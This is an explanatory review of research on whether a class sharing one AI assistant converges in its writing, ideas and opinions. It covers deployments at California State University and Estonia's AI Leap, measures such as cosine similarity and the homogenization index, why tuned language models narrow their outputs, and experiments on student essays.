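# When a whole class learns with the same AI assistant: the evidence on convergence in writing, reasoning and beliefs

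## The question, and how sameness within a class is measured

In research on artificial intelligence and education, homogenization means that people's work differs less than it would have if the same people had worked on their own. The worry concerns language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce likely continuations and that developers then tune to give answers people rate well. Students began using the best-known assistant of this kind, OpenAI's ChatGPT, after its release in November 2022, mostly individually and by choice. Since 2025, some universities and at least one country have provided a single assistant for all their students. If thousands of students on the same course give the same assignment to the same assistant, their essays, ideas, reasoning and opinions may become more alike, and they may rely on it for things they would otherwise have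 worked out themselves. Researchers have seldom tested this directly.

### Who now shares an assistant

The California State University (CSU), a public system with more than 470,000 students and 63,000 staff, has OpenAI's largest contract with any higher education institution. Its first contract, signed in January 2025, was for 18 months of ChatGPT Edu, the university edition of the chatbot, at $17 million. In May 2026 it renewed for three years at $13 million a year, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California State University renews controversial system-wide contract with OpenAI* (2026). The San Bernardino campus, CSUSB, tells students that the assistant is free for them and that the contract runs through July 2029.

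People who have an account don't necessarily use it regularly. Torres (2026), in *CSU system renews $39M OpenAI contract*, reported in September that roughly 47% of CSU staff and students had activated theirs. People who share a licence may also get answers from different versions of the assistant. At San Bernardino, users can build custom versions of ChatGPT, and the system switches them to another model when they reach a usage limit.

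Estonia has done something similar for upper secondary schools across the country. Its programme, AI Leap, began with teachers in August 2025 and gave students access to an app in late January 2026. Apolitical's *AI Leap*, a case study for public servants, reports that the pilot year covered 154 schools, about 20,000 students in grades 10 and 11, and 4,900 teachers. The app runs on ChatGPT, but OpenAI and researchers at the University of Tartu set it up to behave like a tutor. A student who asks for an essay on the Greek gods first gets questions about what the essay is for. By March 2026 students had activated 7,700 accounts and were using just under half of them each week, so fewer than one in five students with access used the app weekly.

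The programme is still growing. Eurydice's *Estonia* (2025), a notice from the European Union's education information network, describes a plan to add vocational schools and a new tenth grade in 2026, some 38,000 students in all. Vocational schools are now joining, and the programme's head, Ivo Visak, knew of none that had not asked to, according to *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026), an article in the Estonian teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht.

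Estonia also built in a randomized trial, with results due in late 2026. Apolitical lists its outcomes as learning, motivation, persistence, learning strategies and self-regulation. Neither that list nor the twelve risks that the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics identified in the first half of 2026, which AI Leap publishes on its website, includes how alike students' work becomes. The nearest risk is "value drift", the possibility that an app controlled by a foreign company passes on values at odds with those of the Estonian state. This differs from students becoming more alike, because their values could all move the same distance in the same direction and leave the differences between students unchanged.

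### More alike than what?

Discussions of AI and sameness tend to run three comparisons together, and the answers could easily differ.

Many experiments compare people who have one assistant with people who have none. This isolates the assistant's effect, but it is a poor guide to the choice a school faces, because students use AI even when their school doesn't provide it. Apolitical reports that between 64% and 90% of Estonian students were already using commercial tools such as ChatGPT for schoolwork before AI Leap.

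A university deciding whether to license one AI assistant for all its students needs to know whether sharing it would make them more alike than using several different ones. If ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude all suggest much the same arguments for a given essay, a class with free choice will converge about as much as a class with a common licence. If their suggestions differ, the common licence will reduce variety somewhat. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this question than most studies. It compared writers who had no AI, a single general assistant, or a pair of assistants with specialised roles. However, some writers in the single-assistant group had Claude Opus 4.6 and others had a different model, so the group did not share one assistant.

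Classes have always shared sources such as a textbook, a lecturer and, more recently, the first page of search results. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in their review of the field, *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, note that global communication technologies were already contributing to a gradual loss of variety in language and thought before language models arrived. An experiment whose control group writes without any materials will therefore probably overstate how much sameness the assistant adds in a class where everybody has read the same chapter.

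### The experiment that would answer the question

A hypothetical experiment could follow sixty first-year cohorts on the same course at comparable universities. Researchers would randomly assign twenty cohorts to use the same AI model for everybody, twenty to use a mixture in which students in the same seminar have different models, and twenty to use none. All sixty would write the same kinds of assignment before the random assignment, during the year and some weeks after the assistants were removed. Each time, researchers would measure how much the students within a cohort differed. The final round, written without assistance, would be needed to tell whether students had come to think more alike or only their texts had become more similar. Adding a group of cohorts that shared a set of model answers on paper would allow a comparison with older sources.

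Researchers have to randomly assign whole cohorts rather than individual students, partly because students pass on what the assistant told them and partly because variety is a property of a group. A cohort of 300 students therefore yields one figure for its variety, and a trial with two cohorts has something close to two observations for this purpose. Researchers would also want to compare students across cohorts. If a whole country uses one assistant, a class in Tartu and a class in Narva may become more alike, and measuring variety only within each class would not detect that.

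The closest study to this so far is *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?* (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, 2026), a trial at Bocconi University in Milan with several OpenAI employees among its authors. In November 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 13 intact first-year classes, 1,053 students in all, to one of four conditions: ChatGPT Edu (with GPT-4o), a short training in causal reasoning, both, or neither. The students had to advise the university's merchandise shop, in at most 180 words, on how to get more alumni to know about it and use it. ChatGPT alone raised the graders' score by 0.86 points on a five-point scale, from a base of 2.09, but barely changed the distance between each student's core idea and those of other students. The training in causal reasoning increased that distance, with or without ChatGPT.

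On this evidence, a shared assistant can improve a class's answers without narrowing its ideas. I would not rely heavily on this result, because only six of the 13 classes provide evidence for the plain comparison of ChatGPT with nothing, and each student wrote one short answer in one session. The trial also had no group in which students used different models, and no later test without the assistant. Asirvatham and colleagues describe their measure of sameness as the distance to the ideas of "all the other participants". If that includes students in the other conditions, ChatGPT users' ideas could have become more like each other and less like everyone else's without changing the average distance much.

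Every other kind of study lacks some part of the ideal experiment. Laboratory experiments such as the one by Kumar and colleagues assign people at random and control the task, but the participants usually never meet and write for only a few minutes. In scripted rewriting, researchers give a model existing essays with a fixed instruction and compare the results with the originals. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026) used this method to build a set of 6,875 essays. The method shows how a model changes a text when no student is involved, but a real student may reject half of the suggestions. Natural experiments compare the work of real cohorts before and after an outside event, usually the release of ChatGPT. The students and assignments are real, but other changes in the same years may also have affected the work, and researchers often cannot tell who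 used which assistant.

Course trials introduce an AI assistant into randomly chosen real classes, and their number is rising quickly. Stanford AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counts 52 causal papers on generative AI in education in November 2026, up from 20 in March. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covers 7,200 students and randomizes by course, so that everyone in a course has equal access, but it measures learning, engagement and satisfaction. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* reports grades and participation. Such trials can collect thousands of assignments without measuring how similar students' work is within a class. Where researchers have kept the texts, they could still make that comparison.

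### Turning essays into numbers

To say how alike two essays are, researchers usually begin with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred of them, that a language model computes from a text in such a way that texts with similar meaning get similar lists. One can picture each list as an arrow from a common starting point. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, u and v:

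cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and ‖u‖ is the length of the arrow u. The value is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. For a class of n students, mean pairwise similarity is the average over every possible pair:

S = [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ cos(uᵢ, uⱼ), over all pairs with i < j

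Some studies report distance, 1 minus the cosine, in which case a higher figure means more variety.

Suppose three students, Ana, Ben and Clara, each write an essay about school uniforms, and each essay's embedding is an arrow of length 1 described by only two numbers. The first number reflects how far the essay argues from cost, and the second how far it argues from freedom of expression. (The numbers in real embeddings don't have such clear meanings.) Without an assistant, Ana's essay is at (1, 0), Ben's is at (0, 1) and Clara's is at (0.6, 0.8). With an assistant, Ana's is at (0.8, 0.6), and Ben's and Clara's are both at (0.6, 0.8).

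| Pair | Similarity without the assistant | Similarity with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0 | 0.96 |
| Ana and Clara | 0.6 | 0.96 |
| Ben and Clara | 0.8 | 1 |
| Mean | 0.47 | 0.97 |

Ana's and Ben's essays had nothing in common at first and ended up almost the same. An essay can also become less distinctive without being changed. Clara's stayed the same, but Ben's changed until it duplicated hers.

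Other studies start from scores. A grader, human or machine, rates every essay on some feature such as depth of argument, and researchers compare the variance of those ratings, which is the average squared distance from the class mean. Writing σ² for the variance, Inoshita and colleagues use two versions of the comparison:

variance ratio = σ²(without AI) / σ²(with AI)

homogenization index = 1 − σ²(with AI) / σ²(without AI)

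A ratio above 1, or an index above 0, means less variety with AI. If the variance falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the ratio is 4 and the index is 0.75, so three quarters of the variance is gone. Averaging the index over several features can mislead, because the index can never exceed 1 but has no lower limit. Halving the variance gives +0.5 and doubling it gives −1, so one of each averages −0.25, which looks like a gain in variety even though the two changes cancel.

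For arrows of length 1, the sample variance (with divisor n − 1), summed over all coordinates, is exactly 1 − S. In the example, this total falls from 0.53 to 0.027, which gives a variance ratio of 20 and a homogenization index of 0.95. Converting similarity to variance is useful because similarity figures can make a large change look small. For instance, a rise in mean similarity from 0.80 to 0.84 removes a fifth of the variance.

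### Wording, ideas and marks

Variety in wording and variety in ideas can move in opposite directions. The simplest measures of wording count how many different words or phrases a set of texts contains. Suppose three students all advise the university shop to sell hoodies at the graduation ceremony, but one writes of a pop-up store, another of a temporary stand and the third of a kiosk. Their answers would score as varied on these measures, but a good embedding would place them close together because the advice is the same. Assistants can easily produce this pattern because they choose words partly at random and can phrase one point in many ways. Inoshita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Guo and colleagues, which found that tuning models to follow instructions increased the variety of their vocabulary but constrained variety in sentence structure and meaning.

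Sourati and colleagues treat style, perspective and reasoning as separate kinds of diversity. Two students may use the same reasoning but reach opposite conclusions, or agree for different reasons. An embedding combines all three kinds in one list of numbers, so two texts may score as similar because they share a tone or layout, even when their arguments differ. Results about vocabulary are therefore weak evidence about opinions, and vice versa.

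Class averages don't measure how similar students' work is. Marks of 2, 3 and 4 have the same mean as marks of 3, 3 and 3, and when the average rises, the spread may have grown, shrunk or stayed the same. Even the spread of marks is a weak guide, since two essays that both earn a 4 may share all of their ideas or none. In the Bocconi trial, graders gave lower scores to answers whose core idea was further from other people's. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026), the company's own summary of the trial, concedes that a traditional rubric can reward a clear answer while overlooking an idea that no other student had. A department that tracks only marks could therefore lose much of the variety in its students' work without noticing.

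### Where the measures go wrong

Differences in length can distort measures of sameness. A long essay has room for more of the standard points, so two long essays can overlap more than two short ones. Counts of different words also depend on length, because longer texts reuse more words. Assistants can change length a great deal. The student essays that Inoshita and colleagues started from averaged 3,173 characters. Asking the assistant only to improve them reduced the average to 2,865, while asking it to strengthen the argument and add counterarguments raised it to 5,111. Researchers can cut texts to a common length or set a limit in advance, as the Bocconi team did, though a limit still lets some students write much less than others.

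A shared topic raises similarity whatever tools people use. In the Bocconi trial, the students' answers had an average similarity of between 0.75 and 0.81 to the recommendations of three experts, on the researchers' own measure, and this average includes students who had no ChatGPT. A high score is therefore evidence of homogenization only if it exceeds that of a group that did the same task without AI. Mixing topics causes a subtler error, because the variance of a mixed set includes the gap between the topic averages. If an assistant closes that gap, the total variance falls even when students on each topic differ as much as before. Inoshita and colleagues used essays on two questions, car-free cities and the American electoral college, and the unaided essays scored differently on the two for five of the six features they rated. They consider this harmless for comparisons of variance, but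 reporting each topic separately would remove the doubt.

AI graders pose a further problem because they may give nearly the same score to any fluent text. In the same study, GPT-5 rated each essay from 1 to 5 on cohesion, meaning how well its parts connect. The least cohesive third of the essays averaged 2.09 before rewriting and 4.07 after, while the most cohesive third went from 3.49 to 4.12, so the gap shrank from 1.40 points to 0.05. Perhaps the rewriting made all the essays about equally cohesive. Or perhaps GPT-5 gives roughly a 4 to any smooth text from GPT-5-mini, the related model that did the rewriting, and so misses differences a teacher would notice. The researchers ran the grader three times and got stable scores, which rules out random noise but neither of these explanations. Human graders who don't know which essays were rewritten could determine which one is right.

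The last trap is statistical. A class of 30 has 435 pairs of essays, and it is tempting to treat them as 435 observations. Each essay appears in 29 of those pairs, though, so one eccentric student produces 29 low similarities at a stroke. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) handles the overlap with a statistical model that allows for it, and then checks the result with one average per story, 97 in all, which it treats as independent. They are not quite independent: Ana's average includes her similarity to Ben, and Ben's average includes the same number. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) points out that ordinary tests on such averages understate the uncertainty, and uses a jackknife instead. This means leaving out one participant at a time, recalculating the group's mean similarity S₍₋ᵢ₎ each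 time, and seeing how much it jumps about:

standard error = √[ ((n − 1)/n) × Σ (S₍₋ᵢ₎ − S̄)² ]

where S̄ is the average of the recalculated values. For the three students without an assistant, leaving out Ana gives 0.8, leaving out Ben gives 0.6 and leaving out Clara gives 0. The standard error comes to 0.48, twice the 0.24 that one gets by treating the three pairs as independent. The leap from 0.47 to 0.97, dramatic as it looks, is then only about one standard error, and three students could produce it by luck. When a trial assigns whole classes, the thing to leave out is a class and not a student, so even a thousand participants may leave a researcher with only a handful of independent units.

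## Why one assistant steers many students the same way

In 2024 Bruce Maxwell, a professor of computer science at Northeastern University, noticed similar answers while grading exams from an online master's course. The paragraphs shared phrases, word choices and even commas, though they weren't identical, according to The Hechinger Report, a US news organisation that covers education. The students lived in different parts of the country, and Maxwell was fairly sure they hadn't worked together. He suspected AI, but he couldn't tell from the similarities alone who had used it or whether they had all used the same model.

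A shared assistant can make students converge only if they ask it for much the same thing, get similar answers and keep a good part of them. If students all start from their own plans, or discard most of what they get, they shouldn't converge much. Researchers have studied the requests, the answers and the students' reactions separately, but never together in one real class.

### What students ask for

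Jelson, Manesh and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study to Understand How Students Use ChatGPT for Writing Essays*, recorded 313 messages that 70 college students sent while writing essays about machines replacing human workers. The task came from a sample paper for the ACT, a US college entrance test. Students could choose whether to use a copy of ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, in a separate tab.

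Of the 70 students, 22 asked for an entire essay, usually in their first message. Nine of them said something about the view they wanted to defend. The other 13 supplied only the assignment, so the model received almost identical input from each, and any differences between the essays they got back came from chance in the model's output.

Most of the others did more of the work themselves. Thirty-eight students sent at least one planning question, such as a request for examples or for the pros and cons of automation, and 21 asked for proofreading. Proofreading leaves a student's argument largely unchanged, but planning questions may shape it, because two students who both ask for the pros and cons of automation may build different essays on the same list. Students with less confidence in their writing sent more messages overall but were no more likely to ask for whole passages.

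These figures probably overstate ordinary use, since the researchers advertised a study about essay writing and ChatGPT. Still, they suggest that a class with one assistant would use it very unevenly.

### Why a model's answers bunch together

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, so two students who type the same request can get different answers. The answers tend to differ more when the model spreads its probabilities more evenly. Users or developers can flatten the probabilities by raising a setting called temperature, but this changes little if one token already has nearly all the probability.

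Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this spread with what they call the branching factor:

B = exp(average entropy per token)

The branching factor, B, is calculated from entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, and can be read as the number of equally likely options at a typical step. Yang and colleagues compared base models, trained only to continue text, with versions of the same models tuned to act as assistants. Tuning reduced B by a factor of two to five overall, and at the start of an answer B could fall from 12 to 1.2. Over five tokens, a branching factor of 12 corresponds to about 249,000 equally likely openings, while a factor of 1.2 corresponds to between two and three. The opening matters a good deal because every later token depends on it.

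Human ratings are one reason for the narrowing. In a common form of tuning, people rate a model's answers, developers train a second program to predict the ratings, and they then adjust the model so that its answers score well. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters prefer text that sounds familiar, even when it is no better. They write the reward for an answer y to a request x, leaving out noise, as:

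r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_base(y | x)

Here r_true is how good the answer really is, π_base is the probability that the base model gives it, and α is the strength of the preference for typical text. Training also includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving too far from the base model. The best solution to that training problem is:

π_tuned(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

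If α is above zero, then γ is above one. Raising probabilities to a power above one increases the large ones relative to the small ones. Suppose the base model could produce three arguments against school uniforms, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With γ = 3, these become 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The chance that two students get the same argument rises from 38% to 64%, even if all three arguments are equally good.

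To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had judged equally correct and checked which answer in each pair the raters found more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero. But equally correct answers can still differ in quality, and the more typical one may also be clearer, in which case the raters were partly rewarding clarity.

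A model can also become narrow by copying narrow examples, before anybody's preferences come into it. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, examined Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released the intermediate versions. They drew 16 answers to each prompt on 15 kinds of task and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The version built for step-by-step reasoning lost 62% of the base model's variety when it learned to imitate example answers written by two other models. The next stage, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, removed another 4%. A general-purpose version, with examples from more sources, lost 38% in the first stage and 23% in the second. Both versions ended with little more than a third of the original variety, though the comparison isn't clean, because the developers built the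 general-purpose version on top of the reasoning one. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's habit of writing about a character named Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its tuning data.

Karouzos and colleagues found that, on story prompts, the reasoning model's variety of phrasing rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on their scale while its variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A teacher would find this narrowing hard to spot because the wording differs from story to story. An AI judge preferred these stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, so each student has a good reason to accept a story that resembles everybody else's. Some loss of variety is also an improvement. On one programming test, only 38% of the fall was narrowing among correct answers, and the rest came from the model making fewer mistakes.

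The chat format adds to the effect. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that the hidden markers separating a user's turn from the model's reply make answers more similar in meaning, even at high temperature.

A student working alone may never notice that the assistant is steering classmates the same way. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to name a US state, the models repeatedly answered California or Texas. When they asked for a list of states with probabilities, the probabilities came close to how often each state appears in a large collection of text. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) treats this gap as a general fault of tuned models. So thirty students who each ask for one idea may mostly get the same one, even though a single student who asks for ten can get a reasonable range.

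### How similar the answers are

Maxwell passed his observation on to a former student, Liwei Jiang, who tested it on more than 70 models. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had each model answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each. The requests came from real conversations with chatbots, and included one for a social media page motto. In 79% of cases, the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of a model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. A sampling method meant to increase variety helped only a little.

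Different models also gave similar answers. Average similarity between pairs of models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, so students who choose different assistants may still get similar answers. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues analysed 25 models in detail and found that the 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models on average. They don't settle on a cause, but suggest that the models may share training data or have been trained on text from other models. Jiang was less cautious with The Hechinger Report and blamed tuning towards what people prefer.

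Much of the similarity in these scores comes from answering the same question. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that Jiang and colleagues' baseline was pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which score about 0.11. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains.

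Counting ideas avoids the difficulty. Jiang and colleagues reported that when they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, the answers formed two groups, one about a river and one about a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues used a language model to label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 90% of the answers they obtained from 43 of the original models, and a weaver in 3%. A river also appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 mostly newer models. If 30 students each drew an answer from those 750, about 24 would get a river.

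Answers about time were among the least varied across the twelve subjects that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so time is close to a worst case. The metaphor is also an old human one, and a class without AI might choose it often too. Neither team has human answers for comparison. Schaeffer's team collected a small sample from online workers but set it aside because they suspected that most of the answers came from AI.

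The wording of a request affects how varied a model's answers are. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings, such as telling the model that it was a poet known for startling images. The most effective ones reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%, but did not reliably increase the number of distinct ideas. Students who put the task in their own words may therefore get somewhat more varied answers than students who paste in the assignment.

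### What writers do with a suggestion

Similar answers matter only if students use them. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) asked 19 adults in the US and UK to write a short opinion on whether social media is good for society. Whenever a writer paused for about two seconds, a suggested continuation appeared at the cursor. Immediately after each session, the researchers replayed it on screen and asked the writer what they had been thinking at each point.

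These writers began by searching their memory for something to say, as classic accounts of writing describe, but when a suggestion arrived they turned to deciding whether they agreed with it. "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading," one of them said. Several accepted sentences that merely didn't contradict what they had planned. The writers then shortened the suggested text, put it into their own words or added a personal story, but often kept its point.

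Psychologists call this effect anchoring, meaning that people's later thinking stays close to the first figure or idea they meet. It influenced some writers even when they disagreed with the assistant. One writer whose assistant praised social media wanted to argue against its points, and so wrote about the topics it had raised. In a class, students would then hold different opinions but all discuss the same few issues.

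Even so, the writers felt in control because they could reject or edit anything, but they had no say in which ideas the assistant suggested. A student who feels in control of the text has little reason to look for ideas the assistant didn't suggest.

Bhat and colleagues also analysed logs of 1,291 writing sessions from an earlier experiment on whether biased autocomplete changes people's opinions. In 462 sessions people wrote without AI, and in the rest they had an assistant that suggested text either praising or criticising social media. Those with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only 7.5% sooner, apparently because reading the suggestions took time. A topic's share of the suggestions accounted for 85% of the variation in its share of the final texts. Compared with writers who saw no suggestions on a topic, those who saw at least one had about four times the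 odds of writing about it, and 1.65 times the odds of doing so in words they typed themselves.

The odds probably exaggerate the assistant's influence. It continued whatever the writer had started, so a person already writing about bullying would get suggestions about bullying. Comparing the two assistants gives better evidence, because the writers didn't choose which one they got, and the groups wrote about different things. On a map of sentence embeddings, each group with an assistant clustered towards one side, while people without AI covered the whole area. The map doesn't measure variance, but it fits what we would expect from the interviews.

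How far this applies to schools is uncertain. The assistant ran on GPT-3, a model from 2020, and the researchers made it opinionated so that its influence would be easy to see. A one-sided assistant will narrow the range of topics almost by design. A chatbot such as ChatGPT also responds only when prompted, rather than offering text at every pause. But it can write a complete essay before the student has written a word, as the 22 students in Jelson and colleagues' study requested.

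### A simple model of the mixture

A little arithmetic shows how the pieces fit together. The model below is an illustration, and nobody has estimated its numbers from a class. Suppose that one number describes each essay, for example how strongly it favours school uniforms, and that the essay is a weighted average:

essay = (1 − w) × student's own idea + w × assistant's offer

The weight w runs from 0, for a student who ignores the assistant, to 1, for one who copies it. If the offers have nothing to do with what each student was already thinking, the variance across the class is:

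σ²(essay) = (1 − w)² σ²(student) + w² σ²(assistant)

Suppose the students' own ideas have a variance of 1 and the assistant's suggestions have a variance of 0.2. With w = 0.5, the variance of the essays is 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30, which is 70% lower than the variance of the students' own ideas. With w = 0.31, the share of text that writers accepted in Bhat and colleagues' study, the variance of the essays is about 0.50. That share is only a rough stand-in for w, because the suggestions also influenced what people typed themselves.

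More varied offers help, but even if they vary as much as the students' own ideas, the variance at w = 0.5 is only 0.50, because averaging two unrelated numbers pulls extreme values towards the middle. To keep all the original variety, the offers would need (2 − w)/w times the variance of the students' ideas, or three times at w = 0.5.

Things change if the assistant builds on each student's own draft. The offers are then related to the students' ideas, and the formula gains a third term:

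σ²(essay) = (1 − w)² σ²(student) + w² σ²(assistant) + 2w(1 − w) × Cov(student, assistant)

The covariance, Cov, is positive when students with unusual ideas get offers that are unusual in the same direction, and negative when the offers are unusual in the opposite direction.

| What the assistant offers (w = 0.5) | Variance of offers | Covariance | Variance of essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much the same thing to everybody | 0.2 | 0 | 0.30 |
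| Ideas as varied as the students' own | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Ideas three times as varied | 3 | 0 | 1.00 |
| A narrow range that follows each draft | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| A wide range that follows each draft | 1 | 0.8 | 0.90 |
| A wide range that opposes each draft | 1 | −0.8 | 0.10 |

As the last row illustrates, an assistant can respond closely to every student and still reduce variety. If it always supplies the other side of the student's argument, it moves all the students towards the same balanced essay. A teacher may want that, but it would still count as a large loss of variety.

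How closely the AI's suggestions follow a student's thinking depends partly on how much the student tells it. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (2023) presents a formal model in which people weigh the effort of explaining what they want against how well the result fits them. If they explain little, the AI fills the gaps with what is typical, and the results converge. In the model, making it easier to communicate what they want restores some variety. The 13 students who pasted in only the assignment are the extreme case, since they told the AI nothing about themselves.

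The formula also gives every student the same w, but w varies in the logs of real students. Suppose half of a class ignores the assistant and the other half copies it. If both halves have the same average position, the variance of the class is 0.60, the average of 1 for the first half and 0.2 for the second. If their averages are two points apart, the gap adds 1 and the variance rises to 1.60. A researcher who measured only the whole class would report an increase in variety, although half of the students had handed in nearly the same essay.

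## Writing experiments with one model

An early experiment tested whether any language model makes people's writing more alike, or only one that developers have tuned on human feedback. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, hired 38 freelance writers to write opinion essays of about 300 words, each on one of ten topics, such as the most important things students learn at school. In each session a writer produced one essay alone, one with GPT-3, a base model, and one with InstructGPT, a version tuned on human feedback. When working with a model, the writer could press the tab key to see five possible continuations, then accept, edit or ignore them. This gave 100 essays of each kind.

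To compare content, Padmakumar and He had another model summarise each essay as a list of key points, then measured how far the lists for the same topic used the same words in the same order. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap was 0.1536 for writers working alone, 0.1578 with GPT-3 and 0.1660 with InstructGPT. Only the InstructGPT essays were significantly more alike than the solo essays, and the increase was small, at 8%. After merging similar key points, Padmakumar and He also found that 94% of those in the solo essays were distinct, compared with 88% in the InstructGPT essays. They tested that gap by shuffling essays between the two groups 1,000 times, which avoids treating pairs that share an essay as separate observations.

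The writers used both models about equally, accepting suggestions around 70% of the time and taking roughly a third of their text from them. But InstructGPT's five suggestions overlapped each other nearly twice as much as GPT-3's (0.20 against 0.11), which fits the narrowing that later researchers measured in tuned models. The convergence came mainly from text the model inserted, while the phrases people typed themselves were as varied as in the solo essays. Bhat and colleagues did find that their assistant influenced what people typed, but it was deliberately one-sided.

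InstructGPT didn't clearly improve the essays either. Ten essays from each setting received similar ratings for relevance, grammar and depth. The writers were experienced, and Padmakumar and He doubt that the results apply to students who are learning to write. Kumar and colleagues found that newer assistants do improve essays on topics from the same newspaper series, but that essays written with a single assistant had less varied ideas than those written with a pair of specialised assistants.

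### One model, three prompts

Inoshita and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rewrite 1,375 student essays about car-free cities or the American electoral college, using three prompts. In the vague prompt, they told it to improve the essay and keep the general direction. In the structured prompt, they told it to strengthen the argument, add counterarguments and rebuttals, and connect the paragraphs more logically, while keeping the student's perspective. In the third prompt, they allowed it to rewrite the essay in its own way and restructure it completely. They also had it write 1,375 essays using only the assignment and its source materials.

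The table gives the homogenization index for GPT-5's ratings of five features, where a positive number means less variety than in the students' originals.

| Feature | Vague prompt | Structured prompt | Free rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion (how well the parts connect) | +0.78 | +0.68 | +0.69 |
| Structural originality (departure from standard layouts) | +0.36 | +0.29 | +0.52 |
| Argument depth (steps of reasoning between claim and evidence) | +0.47 | −0.89 | +0.52 |
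| Perspective plurality (how many viewpoints, and how well combined) | −0.30 | −0.04 | −0.46 |
| Movement between abstract claims and concrete examples | −0.36 | −0.41 | −0.31 |

The variance in cohesion fell by 68% to 78%, and the variance in structural originality fell by 29% to 52%. Under the vague prompt, the least, middle and most cohesive thirds of the essays started with average cohesion scores between 2.09 and 3.49, and all ended up near 4.1. The rewritten essays still differed slightly in cohesion, but those differences were almost unrelated to how cohesive the originals were. The AI grading may still explain some of this convergence, though variance fell on both topics and under all three prompts.

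The most surprising result is that argument depth varied less under the vague prompt but more under the structured one. Inoshita and colleagues conclude that a specific instruction makes the essays diverge because the model responds to each student's draft. Their AI-only essays suggest a simpler explanation, that the extra variety may be the model's own variation from one answer to the next. These essays, written without any student's draft, had an average depth of 3.37 and a standard deviation of 0.35, almost the same as the 3.36 and 0.37 for student essays rewritten under the structured prompt. The students' originals averaged 2.13, with a standard deviation of 0.27. Checking whether the deepest originals also became the deepest rewrites would help to settle this.

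Perspective plurality became more varied under two of the prompts and hardly changed under the structured one. Almost all of the increase came from the essays on the electoral college rather than those on car-free cities. The structured prompt raised the average score for this feature from 1.62 to 3.43, as expected, because it told the model to add counterarguments to every essay. If the model added the same counterargument each time, the essays would become more alike in a way these scores don't measure. Counting new ideas would reveal this, as was done in a study of 2,200 college admissions essays that Inoshita and colleagues cite.

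On all five features combined, the rewritten essays were much closer to the AI-only essays than to their own originals. Because a script did the rewriting, the results apply to a class in which every student hands in the assistant's first answer unread. Students who reject some of the changes would probably converge less, while several rounds of revision might bring their writing even closer to the model's. The experiment also covered only two topics and one rewriting model.

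### Edits that move essays the same way

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) compared AI revisions of student essays with the students' own revisions. They used 86 essays on self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT. Each student had revised a draft after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. On a map of embeddings, the students' revisions moved the essays short distances in many directions. The models' revisions moved them further and in much the same direction, whichever model made them, into an area where no student's essay had been.

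They report such shifts even when the prompt asked only for grammar corrections. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" of self-driving cars. Claude Haiku's grammar edit changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", although the edited sentence still concluded that America wasn't ready for the cars.

But grammar edits moved the essays by only about 0.05 or less, compared with 0.2 to 0.35 for "minimal" edits. The prompt for minimal edits told the model to rewrite the essay at a similar length, so it asked for more than most people would call minimal. In the main comparison, the models also saw the expert's comments, some of which concerned claims and evidence, so a model may have been following those comments when its grammar edit changed the argument. A student who asks only for corrections probably risks far less than one who asks for a rewrite.

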